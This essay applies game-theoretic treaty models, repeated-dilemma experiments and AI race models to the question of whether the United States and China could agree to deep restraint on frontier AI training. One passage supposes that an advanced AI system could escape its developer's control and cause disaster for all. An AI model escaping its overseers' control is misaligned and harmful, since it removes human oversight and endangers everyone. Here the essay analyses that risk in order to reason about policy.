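# Can a two-power AI duopoly agree to deep restraint? What treaty and bargaining models predict for the United States and China

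## Why treaty models predict that broad agreements will be shallow

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the early 1990s, economists have used it to study when countries will join and keep treaties that protect something they share, such as the climate or a fishery. They usually find that few countries will join a voluntary treaty that requires a lot of them, so treaties with many members tend to require little.

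Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Suppose the two governments considered a treaty to limit how large a system anyone on their territory may train, or to stop such training for some years. Each might prefer mutual restraint to a race, but might like best to press on while the other holds back. No court or police force could compel either of them to comply. Treaty models mostly describe a large number of similar countries, not two giants and some smaller states. To apply the models to AI, we therefore need to know why they predict that broad agreements will be shallow, and how much of that prediction depends on there being many countries.

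Here, the breadth of an agreement means how many of the relevant countries it binds. Depth means how far it moves its members from what each would do alone, measured against the *first best*, the level of restraint that would maximise the combined payoff of all countries. A treaty that every country signs, but that requires each to do only what it already planned, has full breadth and no depth.

### The prisoner's dilemma and free riding

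The simplest model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma. Two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to restrain themselves. Suppose that a country's restraint lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each country then gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if neither does. If only one holds back, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by 1 if it shows no restraint, so both end up with 0 when they could both have had 1.

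A penalty larger than 1 for breaking a promise would solve the problem. Courts can impose such penalties on firms inside one country, but states have no equivalent. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, points out that an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or bear the punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to join and keep it even though no outside authority can force them to.

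Real states also deal with each other repeatedly, so they have something to lose by cheating. How much depends on the discount factor, the weight, from 0 to 1, that a state puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A state with a factor of 0.9 values a payoff of 100 next period as much as 90 now. A government that thinks the contest will be over by next period will act as if its factor were far lower, and threats of later retaliation will do little to deter it.

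With more than two countries, a country can also be tempted to be a free rider, staying outside the treaty and benefiting from the members' restraint without restraining itself. Economists study this with a two-stage participation game. First, each country decides independently whether to join. Then the members choose the restraint that maximises their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

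Nobody cheats in this game. A country that joins does its share, and the only way to shirk is to stay out openly, where the others can see it and adjust. (That is a generous assumption. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, argues that compliance is probably harder to secure than participation, since members go on restraining themselves until they notice that someone has defected.)

A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). Economists borrowed these two tests from the study of price cartels, where a firm outside the cartel can sell at the high price without cutting its own output.

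### Why the coalition stops at three

A worked example from Harstad shows the whole result in a few lines. There are n identical countries and one period. Write x for a country's restraint beyond what it would choose alone. Restraint costs the country bx²/2, so each further step hurts more than the last, and every unit of it is worth c to each of the other countries. A country's payoff is

−bx²/2 + c × (the sum of the others' restraint).

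An outsider only loses by restraining itself, so it chooses x = 0. A coalition of m members also considers how each member's restraint affects the others. At the margin, one more unit of restraint by a member lowers its own payoff by bx and raises the payoff of each of its m − 1 partners by c. The coalition therefore raises x until bx = (m − 1)c, which gives x = (m − 1)c/b for each member. Larger coalitions require more restraint from each member because that restraint benefits more partners.

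A member that leaves saves its entire cost of restraint, (m − 1)²c²/2b. But the m − 1 countries that remain have one partner fewer, so each cuts its restraint by c/b, and the leaver loses (m − 1)c²/b. The ratio of the saving to the loss is (m − 1)/2, so a member gains by leaving whenever m is more than 3.

The table gives the same comparison in numbers, with restraint in units of c/b and payoffs in units of c²/b.

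| Members | Restraint by each member | Payoff to a member who stays | Payoff to that country if it leaves | Does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Yes |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 | Yes |

A coalition of two also passes the external test, but only barely, since a third country gets 2 whether it joins or not. Having no treaty is stable too, because a country that signs alone has no partner to restrain itself for.

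The limit arises because what a member saves by leaving grows with the square of the number of partners, while the punishment for leaving grows only in proportion to that number. The limit doesn't depend on b or c. A higher c (a graver danger, for example) makes losing the others' restraint more harmful, but it also makes the treaty more demanding. These two effects offset each other exactly, so in this model a graver danger doesn't increase membership.

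Barrett's FAO report applies the same model, in different notation, to an example with ten countries. With no treaty, the ten have combined net benefits of 38,000. Full cooperation would raise the total to 200,000. The stable treaty, which has three members, raises it to 57,200, about 12 per cent of the possible gain. Each member gets 4,600 and each of the seven outsiders gets 6,200, so every country would rather be one of the seven. Barrett admits that this makes it hard to see how the treaty would come about in practice, and suggests that differences between countries might determine which ones join.

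The number three depends on the particular curves in the example. When Barrett tried others, the stable treaty ranged from no members to every country. But a more general pattern held. When many countries shared a resource, few signed a treaty if full cooperation would have gained them much more than acting alone, and most signed only if it would have gained them very little. Barrett's explanation is that members can't credibly threaten to punish a country for leaving. If one of a hundred members leaves, the other ninety-nine have almost no reason to change what they do.

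Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached much the same view using two models, a participation game and an infinitely repeated game. His participation game differs slightly from Harstad's because members move before outsiders and take their reactions into account. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, recount that Barrett's simulations of this version could produce anywhere from two signatories to every country, depending on the parameters, but allowed negative emissions. Later work has mostly found smaller numbers. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that studies typically find two or three members. They also cite a proof by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that, with quadratic benefits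 and costs, an agreement can have at most four members, however many countries there are.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, independently reached a similar result. They found that coalitions that are both stable and profitable for their members exist, but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. In the 1991 version of the paper, they add that large coalitions can be stable when countries' environments depend little on one another. This exception fits Barrett's pattern, because a treaty matters least in that case. Members can also use their gains from cooperation to pay outsiders to join, but this enlarges the coalition only if some countries commit to staying in regardless. That condition comes close to assuming the problem is already solved, since a country that will stay in regardless does not need a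 self-enforcing treaty.

### Shallower terms, more members

Real treaties are usually larger than the three-member agreements the participation game predicts. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 members and that more than three quarters have over five. Economists call this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements". It may arise partly because large treaties require little of their members. In the participation game, members always choose the terms that are best for them jointly, and those ambitious terms drive countries out. Perhaps real negotiators deliberately settle for less so that more countries will join.

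*Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) models countries that look for the best terms all of them will accept. They often do better this way than with an ambitious treaty that many refuse. Barrett had to weaken the usual standard of rationality somewhat to get this result.

*Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) drops that step. It keeps the two stability tests and changes only what the members aim for, so that they count a fraction of the harm their emissions do to the group. With quadratic benefits, the ordinary treaty, whose members count all of the harm, is stable with three countries, while one whose members count 65 per cent of it is stable with five. In the paper's two worked cases, global emissions fall and total welfare rises as the terms get milder, until no more countries can be drawn in. The published successor, *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus 2008), reaches the same conclusion with the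 same limit. Modest treaties never reach the first best, because each country still does less than it should even if every country joins.

Suppose the m members of a coalition in Harstad's example put a weight w, between 0 and 1, on their partners' payoffs, so that each restrains itself by w(m − 1)c/b. A member that leaves saves a cost proportional to w² and suffers a punishment proportional to w, so halving w cuts the temptation to leave to a quarter and the punishment only to a half. The coalition holds if m is at most 1 + 2/w, which allows three members at w = 1 and five at w = 0.5. All ten countries in Barrett's example would sign at w = 2/9.

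Applying this formula to Barrett's ten countries gives combined benefits of 102,000, which is 40 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 12 per cent for the ambitious treaty of three. Each member restrains itself by 2c/b in both treaties, while the first best for ten countries is 9c/b, so both treaties have a depth of 22 per cent. The "narrow but deep" treaty is therefore deep only relative to what three countries could do for one another.

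Harstad finds that a broad, shallow agreement beats a narrow, deep one only when there are many potential members and few of them would have joined anyway. With only two countries, the membership ceiling of 1 + 2/w never binds, because it is at least three. Softer terms would therefore reduce depth without adding members, so a government that wants a shallow agreement between two powers needs a different argument for it.

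Shallow treaties may also dissolve sooner than deep ones. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models countries that can join or leave at any moment while their contributions build up a shared stock, such as progress against climate change. The model uses a weight much like Harstad's w. When the game has a fixed end date, membership grows, but before that date the members stop contributing and the agreement dissolves. Agreements with a low weight are broad and shallow, and they dissolve sooner than the narrow, deep agreements that have a high weight.

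Colombo and colleagues still rank the loose agreements higher for both members and outsiders. But the benefits in their model come from a stock, and members' contributions to it remain after the treaty lapses. A pause in AI training might not leave as much behind. If the time went into safety research, some of the gain would last. Otherwise, the race would resume roughly where it stopped, and an early end would do far more harm than it does in the climate model.

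*Modesty Pays* and its successors treat each country as one decision-maker, but in practice voters or legislatures pick the officials who set policy. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (2020) adds this step. If a country joins first and then picks an official to decide its emissions, the choice of official cancels all the extra membership that modest terms had produced. If the official also decides whether to join, the countries can reach the best outcome as judged by those who appointed the officials.

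### Assumptions that may not fit two AI powers

The gloomy result leans on several simplifications, and some of them look doubtful for frontier AI.

In Harstad's model, all countries are the same size. Making them unequal does not reliably make broad agreements deeper. Grabisch and colleagues cite work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions of unequal countries are stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution. These members contribute almost nothing to what the coalition achieves. Two powers that together account for most of a problem are a different case from many unequal countries, because either one's departure would greatly affect the other.

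Harm in the model is additive, so a unit of restraint is worth c no matter who supplies it or how much others supply. This is about right for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but it may be badly wrong for a dangerous technology. If a single unrestrained developer can cause most of the damage, restraint by nine countries out of ten is worth much less than nine tenths of what restraint by all ten would be worth.

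Models with identical countries also give every country identical duties. Gilligan's (2004) *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* shows that identical duties can create the trade-off between breadth and depth in another family of models, where members vote on one policy for everybody. If eleven states, ranked from the keenest to the most reluctant, all join, the median voter is the sixth state, and the common policy is whatever that state wants. If only the five keenest join, the third state is the median voter and the treaty is deeper. Adding reluctant members therefore weakens the terms for everyone. The trade-off disappears when the treaty can set a different level for each state, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did, because a reluctant state can then join on easy terms without loosening anyone else's. Setting different levels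 does not remove the temptation to free ride, but it means that bringing smaller AI powers into a treaty need not weaken what the two large ones owe each other.

The standard game also allows only one treaty. Osmani and Tol modeled two at once, and according to a VoxEU column on their work, the second made little difference when there were many players. The first treaty includes only a few countries, so most remain outside and face the same problem again. With few players, a second treaty includes a large share of those who remain, and most of the world ends up cooperating.

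The size of a stable coalition also depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In the standard game, it assumes that the others will stay in and become only a little less ambitious. Grabisch and colleagues attribute the small coalitions entirely to this way of testing stability. Harstad studies a version in which countries look further ahead and can leave but never rejoin. A coalition of three is still stable, but a coalition of four is not, because one member can leave and the other three will stay. In a coalition of five, each member knows that if it leaves, the remaining four will shrink to three, which is bad enough to keep all five in. The same reasoning makes coalitions of 8, 13 and 20 stable.

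Large coalitions can also form if members choose how long their treaty lasts. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, countries agree on emissions but not on investment in clean technology. When one country stays out, the others may sign for a single period and wait for it to come back. Meanwhile they invest little, because a country that already has clean technology will face demands for deeper cuts in the next round. Emissions rise, which hurts the country that stayed out and makes staying out less attractive. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a marginal cost of clean technology about equal to that of going without energy, Harstad's formulas allow as many as 21 members, so the figure of three is fragile even within climate economics.

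The assumption that matters most for the United States and China is the number of countries. Barrett's algebra covers the case of two, and Barrett notes in a single sentence that both countries then sign. Since no country is left outside the treaty, the terms that are best for its members are also the first best.

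## The view that two powers are few enough for deep restraint

In the treaty models, when there are only two countries, both sign. On the most optimistic reading, this means the United States and China could agree to as much restraint as would be best for both, if they are the only countries whose AI development matters.

The idea that small groups cooperate more easily is older than treaty economics. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group can often provide itself with something all its members want, while a large one usually can't. In a small group, each member notices what the others do and can respond in kind. Olson did not formally prove this conjecture, but Barrett (1997) did in *A Theory of International Cooperation*.

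In Barrett's game, N countries each choose whether to cooperate (here, to restrain themselves) or to defect. If z countries cooperate, each defector gets bz and each cooperator gets dz − c. Here c is what a country gives up by restraining itself, while b and d are what each restrained country is worth to a defector and to a cooperator. (In Harstad's example, b and c mean something else.) Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, so no country would restrain itself alone. Barrett also assumes that d is at least as large as b and that the total payoff is highest when every country cooperates.

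When b and d are 3 and c is 4, each of two countries gets 2 if both hold back and 0 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. In the participation game, a country that signs alone has no reason to restrain itself, so both get 0. If both sign, each gets 2. Both therefore sign and reach the first best.

With five countries and the same numbers, two sign and three stay out. The signatories get 2 each and the outsiders get 6 each. If one of the outsiders joined, it would get only 5. The five countries get 22 in total, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

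The good result for two countries doesn't depend on these payoffs. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) varies how steeply the cost of restraint rises. Three countries join with the quadratic costs that most treaty models use, but only two join when costs rise more steeply. The number never falls below two, so two countries can keep an agreement under conditions where three could not.

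### What happens after a violation

The participation game rules out cheating. To allow for it, game theorists have the countries play the same game repeatedly, with no known last round.

According to the folk theorems, the best-known results about such games, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure for itself if the others opposed it. This holds for any number of players, so two hundred sufficiently patient countries could sustain full cooperation just as two could, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's conjecture.

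Under a simple strategy called Grim, everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then everyone defects forever. In the two-country example, a country that defects gets 3 once and 0 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. Each country also has an interest in carrying out the punishment, because if it keeps restraining itself once the other is defecting forever, it gets −1 instead of 0.

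However, governments can talk after a violation. Suppose China trains a model that the treaty forbids, and the United States responds by abandoning restraint for good. Both now get 0 per round, but both would get 2 if they dropped the punishment and started again. Either could propose this, and the other would accept. So a government that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear a threat of permanent retaliation.

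Barrett therefore requires agreements to be *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that after a violation, the countries that have to punish it must still want, as a group, to do so. Barrett took the concept from the game theorists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin and applied it to treaties with more than two members. Grim fails this test. Tit-for-tat, in which each country copies the other's last move, has a different fault, because after a single defection the two countries can keep retaliating in turn forever, even though either would do better to break the cycle.

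A strategy called Getting-Even passes the test when there are two countries. Each country cooperates unless it has defected fewer times than another country has. After one violation, the offender restrains itself for a round while the others do not. All countries have then defected the same number of times, and they go back to cooperating. An offender that cheated for 20 rounds would have to restrain itself for 20 rounds while the others did not.

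| Round | Each country, if nobody cheats | Violator | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Penance | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Every later round | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cheating leaves the violator worse off, since it gets 2 over the first two rounds instead of the 4 it would get by cooperating. The victim has no reason to end the penance early, because it gets 3 during the penance and would get only 2 by returning to cooperation at once.

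If a third country with the same payoffs is added, the threat is no longer credible. Full cooperation is then worth 5 to each country, but each of the two punishers gets only 3 during the penance round, so both would rather forgive.

The general condition follows in one step. While the offender does penance, it is the only country restraining itself, and each punisher gets b. If the punishers forgive, everyone cooperates and each gets dN − c. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least dN − c, which means that

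N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In other words, each country must gain no more from full cooperation than it would from one other country's restraint if it did nothing in return. When a large group gains a lot from cooperating, its members lose too much by suspending all that cooperation to punish one country.

Barrett shows in an appendix that a large group can't raise the limit by asking only a few members to punish while the rest keep cooperating. Those who keep cooperating lose the benefit of the punishers' restraint, so they would rather forgive the violator. Payments among the innocent members don't raise the limit either.

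Barrett works through three sets of payoffs:

| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 |

The payoffs in the middle row meet Barrett's assumptions only when there are six or seven countries, which is already too many for full cooperation. In the last row, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation because each has only 1 to gain from it, giving up 149 for benefits of 150.

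Two countries always pass this test. A prisoner's dilemma exists between them only if a country does better by defecting against a restrained rival than by cooperating with it, so b must be larger than 2d − c, which means that (b + c)/d is greater than 2. (The 1998 revision of Barrett's paper prints "(b + c)/d < 2" here, which must be a misprint, since both the algebra and Barrett's conclusion require the opposite.) With two countries, the temptation to take advantage of a restrained rival both creates the dilemma and makes the victim willing to punish.

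For the United States and China, getting even might mean that the violator stops its own AI development while the other side catches up. In the model, the violator accepts this penance because refusing only postpones it, and cooperation can't resume until it is over. Barrett assumes that countries are almost perfectly patient, but in the two-country example a discount factor of one third is enough both to deter a violation and to make a violator accept its penance.

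Barrett also found that a treaty that deters countries from leaving can usually deter them from cheating, because the worst a member can do to the others by cheating is to behave as if it had left. If b equals d, the participation game and the repeated game have the same limit on membership. If d is larger, so that restraint becomes more rewarding as others join in, the limit in the repeated game can be slightly tighter. Both limits are always at least two countries.

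Barrett's pessimism about large groups is easier to dispute than the optimism about pairs. The N condition concerns only full cooperation, and Barrett says little about how much partial cooperation a larger group could sustain. Karp and Sakamoto doubt the general claim that countries cooperate least when they need it most, because it depends on the assumed payoffs. They also describe how patient countries could build large agreements without implausible threats. Members abandon a weak agreement and negotiate again, hoping to free ride outside a better one, but stay in a strong agreement provided they think another success is possible yet far from certain. Two countries have one less reason to leave, because neither can hope to free ride on a new agreement that would need both of them.

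### Patience sets the depth

In Barrett's model, countries either restrain themselves or don't. Real governments could also agree to partial restraint, such as a high limit on the computing power used in training instead of a complete halt. Harstad's quadratic payoffs let us calculate how much restraint countries could sustain.

Suppose n countries each agree to restrain themselves by x. As before, restraint costs a country bx²/2, and each unit of it is worth c to every other country. A cheat saves bx²/2 in every round, starting now. Under a Grim-style threat, it loses the others' restraint, worth c(n − 1)x per round, but only from the next round on. With a discount factor of δ, a country therefore keeps its promise if

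bx²/2 ≤ δc(n − 1)x, or x ≤ 2δc(n − 1)/b.

This is Harstad's limit on self-enforcing restraint. Harstad also states it in terms of the weight w that members of a modest treaty put on their partners' payoffs. If all n countries take part, each restrains itself by w(n − 1)c/b, which is a share w of the first best, and the agreement is self-enforcing if w is at most 2δ. In other words,

sustainable depth = min(1, 2δ).

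The next table applies this formula. Its last column, calculated from the same payoffs, shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the countries would get.

| Discount factor | Depth (share of first-best restraint) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 96% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 100% |

Even governments with a discount factor of only 0.3 could get most of the benefit, because the first steps of restraint are the cheapest.

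The formula does not depend on the number of countries. In a larger group, each member has to give up more, which makes cheating more tempting, but a cheat also loses more when the others retaliate. At any given share of the first best, the two effects cancel. Two countries with a discount factor of 0.3 can therefore sustain no larger a share of the first best than twenty countries with the same factor, as long as every country believes the others will retaliate.

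But the threat here is to abandon restraint forever, and renegotiation undermines it. If Getting-Even replaces it, two countries can still reach a depth of 2δ. The violator's penance is just enough to deter it, and the victim prefers to collect the penance however shallow or deep the agreement is. Larger groups are less lucky. Measure payoffs in units of c²/b and suppose that four countries have agreed on the first best. Each punisher gets 3 during a round of penance and would get 4.5 by forgiving, so the threat fails. With three countries, the punishers are exactly indifferent. (A large group might do better if it could make the offender restrain itself by much more than its normal share.)

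In these calculations, which extend Harstad's model, having few parties helps because it makes punishment credible. It doesn't make governments more patient, so two very impatient powers would still get only a shallow agreement.

Ordinary discounting does not rule out full depth. If a round lasts a year and a government discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, its discount factor is about 0.95, nearly twice what full depth requires. But if the government also sees only a 40 per cent chance that the contest will still be open next round, its effective discount factor falls to 0.38 and the sustainable depth to 76 per cent. This assumes that cheating does not affect the chance of the contest ending, and that each side sees a violation within one round. If a hidden violation could decide the contest, the threat of later punishment would deter cheating much less.

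### What people do in repeated dilemmas

In these models, two patient countries can sustain deep restraint. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, since a country that expects its rival to defect forever does best to defect too. Economists have therefore run experiments to find out which outcome people reach.

In the usual experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money through computers. After each round, a random draw with a known probability decides whether the pair plays another. This continuation probability serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start again.

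In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They used the data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan used in 1978. That game's payoffs are in the same proportions as the 3, 2, 0 and −1 of Barrett's two-country example.

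| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The prospect of future play hardly affects beginners, but it strongly affects experienced players in the direction the theory predicts. In pooled data from subjects' seventh games, 49 per cent began by cooperating when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it could not.

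Still, 49 per cent is far from full cooperation, and the rate ranged from zero to 87 per cent across the games in which cooperation could be an equilibrium. Much of the variation depended on how much a player lost by cooperating with someone who defected. This loss doesn't matter in the standard equilibrium test, where each player is sure that the other will cooperate at the start, but real players aren't sure. If a player in Barrett's two-country example thinks the other is equally likely to play Grim or always defect, cooperating is the better bet only at a discount factor of 0.5 or more, compared with one third in the standard test.

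A large loss from cooperating alone can deter players from cooperating even when cooperation could be an equilibrium. In one experiment with a continuation probability of 0.75, a player who cooperated alone lost eight times as much as each player gained from mutual cooperation. Cooperation could have been an equilibrium at any probability of at least 0.5, but a player who thought the other equally likely to cooperate or defect would have needed 0.9. By the seventh game, no player cooperated in the first round. This is a serious problem for the optimistic view, because if each government thinks that holding back alone would be ruinous, both may race even though a deep agreement would be self-enforcing once they had it.

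Experiments on group size mostly support Olson. Many of them use markets in which each firm chooses how much to produce, and all would earn more if all produced less. Firms that hold back output without an explicit agreement are practicing a form of restraint called tacit collusion. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. They found some collusion with two firms. With three, total output tended to match what self-interested firms would produce without colluding, and groups of four or five firms never colluded.

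Later experiments have generally produced similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several, including one by Roux and Thöni that reproduced the contrast between two firms and four, and one by Fonseca and colleagues in which collusion rose as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. More time doesn't seem to produce lasting collusion in larger markets. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let firms interact for 1,200 periods, pairs gradually became more collusive, but no market of four became permanently so.

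In most of these experiments, adding a firm also changes what each firm gains by cheating. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) removed this complication in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*. They put 142 people into groups of two, three, four, six and nine, and chose the payoffs so that cooperation required the same minimum discount factor at every group size. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. Cooperation still fell steadily as groups grew, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Only groups of two or three achieved full cooperation to any real extent.

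They explain that a player in a large group has to trust more people at once. If each player is 80 per cent likely to cooperate, a player in a pair has an 80 per cent chance that the other will cooperate, but a player in a group of nine has a 17 per cent chance that all eight others will. Having only two powers therefore has a second advantage that Barrett's condition leaves out, because each government has to trust only one other.

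In a second version, players could choose any level of cooperation between none and full, which let them start cautiously and build trust. Cooperation fell sharply because too few players were willing to raise their level first. This result should worry anyone who hopes to negotiate deep restraint gradually. If governments behave the same way, a clear rule, such as a ban on training above a fixed size, may be easier to sustain than a sliding scale.

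Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, found that cooperation fell even more steeply as groups grew. Their subjects, undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, earned $20 each in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 each if nobody did. A lone defector got $29, and anyone who cooperated while another player defected got $2. The chance of another round was 75 per cent. After plenty of practice, 50 per cent of players in pairs cooperated in the first round, against 3.5 per cent in groups of four. When the researchers changed the group size halfway through a session, cooperation gradually moved towards the usual level for the new size.

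Reducing the temptation to defect could make up for a larger group. Boczoń and colleagues cut the gain from defecting from $9 to $1, and cut the loss from cooperating when someone else defected by the same amount. Groups of four then sustained about as much cooperation after the first round as pairs had with the original payoffs. In another version, success required only two of the four players to cooperate, but people still cooperated less than in pairs. Each player could hope that two others would cooperate instead. Two powers avoid this problem when restraint requires both of them to hold back.

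Predicting the behaviour of governments from that of students would be rash. The students know the exact payoffs and the chance of another round, and they risk only a few dollars. They also learn by playing the same game repeatedly with new partners, while the United States and China have only one such relationship and may not survive a bad first attempt. The estimates for first games may therefore be the better guide, and in those a longer future increases cooperation only a little. The kind of subject may also matter. In an experiment by Waichman and colleagues, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among managers. Still, because the experiments change only the number of players and hold the payoffs and the future fixed, they give good evidence that the number itself matters, at least when the players can't talk.

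Governments can talk to each other, which can make cooperation much more likely. In one of Boczoń and colleagues' settings, fewer than 1 per cent of players cooperated at the start. When the researchers let players exchange free-form messages before the game, 95 per cent cooperated at the start, and the cooperation rate in later rounds was 80 per cent. Talking had no such effect when the researchers lowered the chance of another round until cooperation was only barely an equilibrium. So diplomacy might well overcome each government's fear of being the only one to hold back, but only if both care enough about their future dealings.

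It also means that these experiments may exaggerate the advantage of two powers over four, since much of that advantage comes from mistrust that conversation can reduce. Barrett's argument depends instead on talk after a violation, when a large group would be tempted to forgive. Boczoń and colleagues' players could talk only before the game began, so their experiment doesn't test Barrett's argument.

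## The view that shared danger, more than the number of powers, decides how deep restraint goes

In Harstad's treaty model, a country's restraint burdens that country and benefits only the others, so no country holds back alone. Advanced AI may be different, because a system that escaped its developer's control could ruin the country that built it as well as everyone else, so a government that races would also endanger itself. On this view, the number of powers matters less than how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

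Suppose that in Barrett's two-country example, with its payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, racing by either country also creates a risk of disaster that lowers both countries' expected payoffs by L. A lone racer then gets 3 − L. If L is more than 1, it would do better to hold back and get 2, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. A country that holds back alone gets −1 − L, while one that joins the race gets −L, because it faces the danger either way. Holding back is better only if the country thinks its rival will hold back with a probability of at least 1/L. The trust each country needs in the other therefore falls as the danger grows, from 67 per cent if L is 1.5 to 10 per cent if L is 10, but it never reaches zero.

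Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. For them, the stag includes commercial gains and avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation caused by one side overestimating the other's threat. They argue in part that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. That point is good for commerce but weaker for military advantage, which one country can gain only at another's expense.

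*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives an exact condition for when the race becomes a stag hunt. It models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

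Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a cost of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and a stag hunt if the cost is larger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20. With a cost of 30, a country gets 60 if both are cautious and 50 if it alone accelerates. If both accelerate, each gets 30, but neither can do better by slowing down alone, since it would then get 10.

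In this model, no disaster is bad enough to rule out a race, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in another model. A player that waits doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when players deploy. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as both sides could retaliate, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. Whether danger alone can stop an AI race therefore depends on whether a country becomes safer by slowing down on its own.

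Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the cost in the example is only 10, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is 10 per cent, a country will stay cautious as long as caution earns it at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating would. At 50 per cent, that minimum rises to 10. Restraint that depends on these interim returns is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away.

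### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race in which the leader can sometimes make itself safer by slowing down. Two developers choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold for how capable an AI system can be without creating any risk. Once the more capable of the two systems passes this threshold, a disaster can strike at any time. The hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) may rise as that system gets further ahead of safety.

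Until a disaster happens, a developer's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because a system already past the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a developer always advances at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, what it does depends on the position of both developers:

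- If they are level and below the threshold, both race up to it.
- If they are level and exactly at the threshold, both advance at speed g, so that they never outrun safety.
- If they are level and slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because the wait would cost too much.
- If one is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may wait for it, race further ahead before waiting, or never wait, whichever pays best.

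To handle a hazard that rises during a race, they use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. The equilibria depend on where it falls:

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

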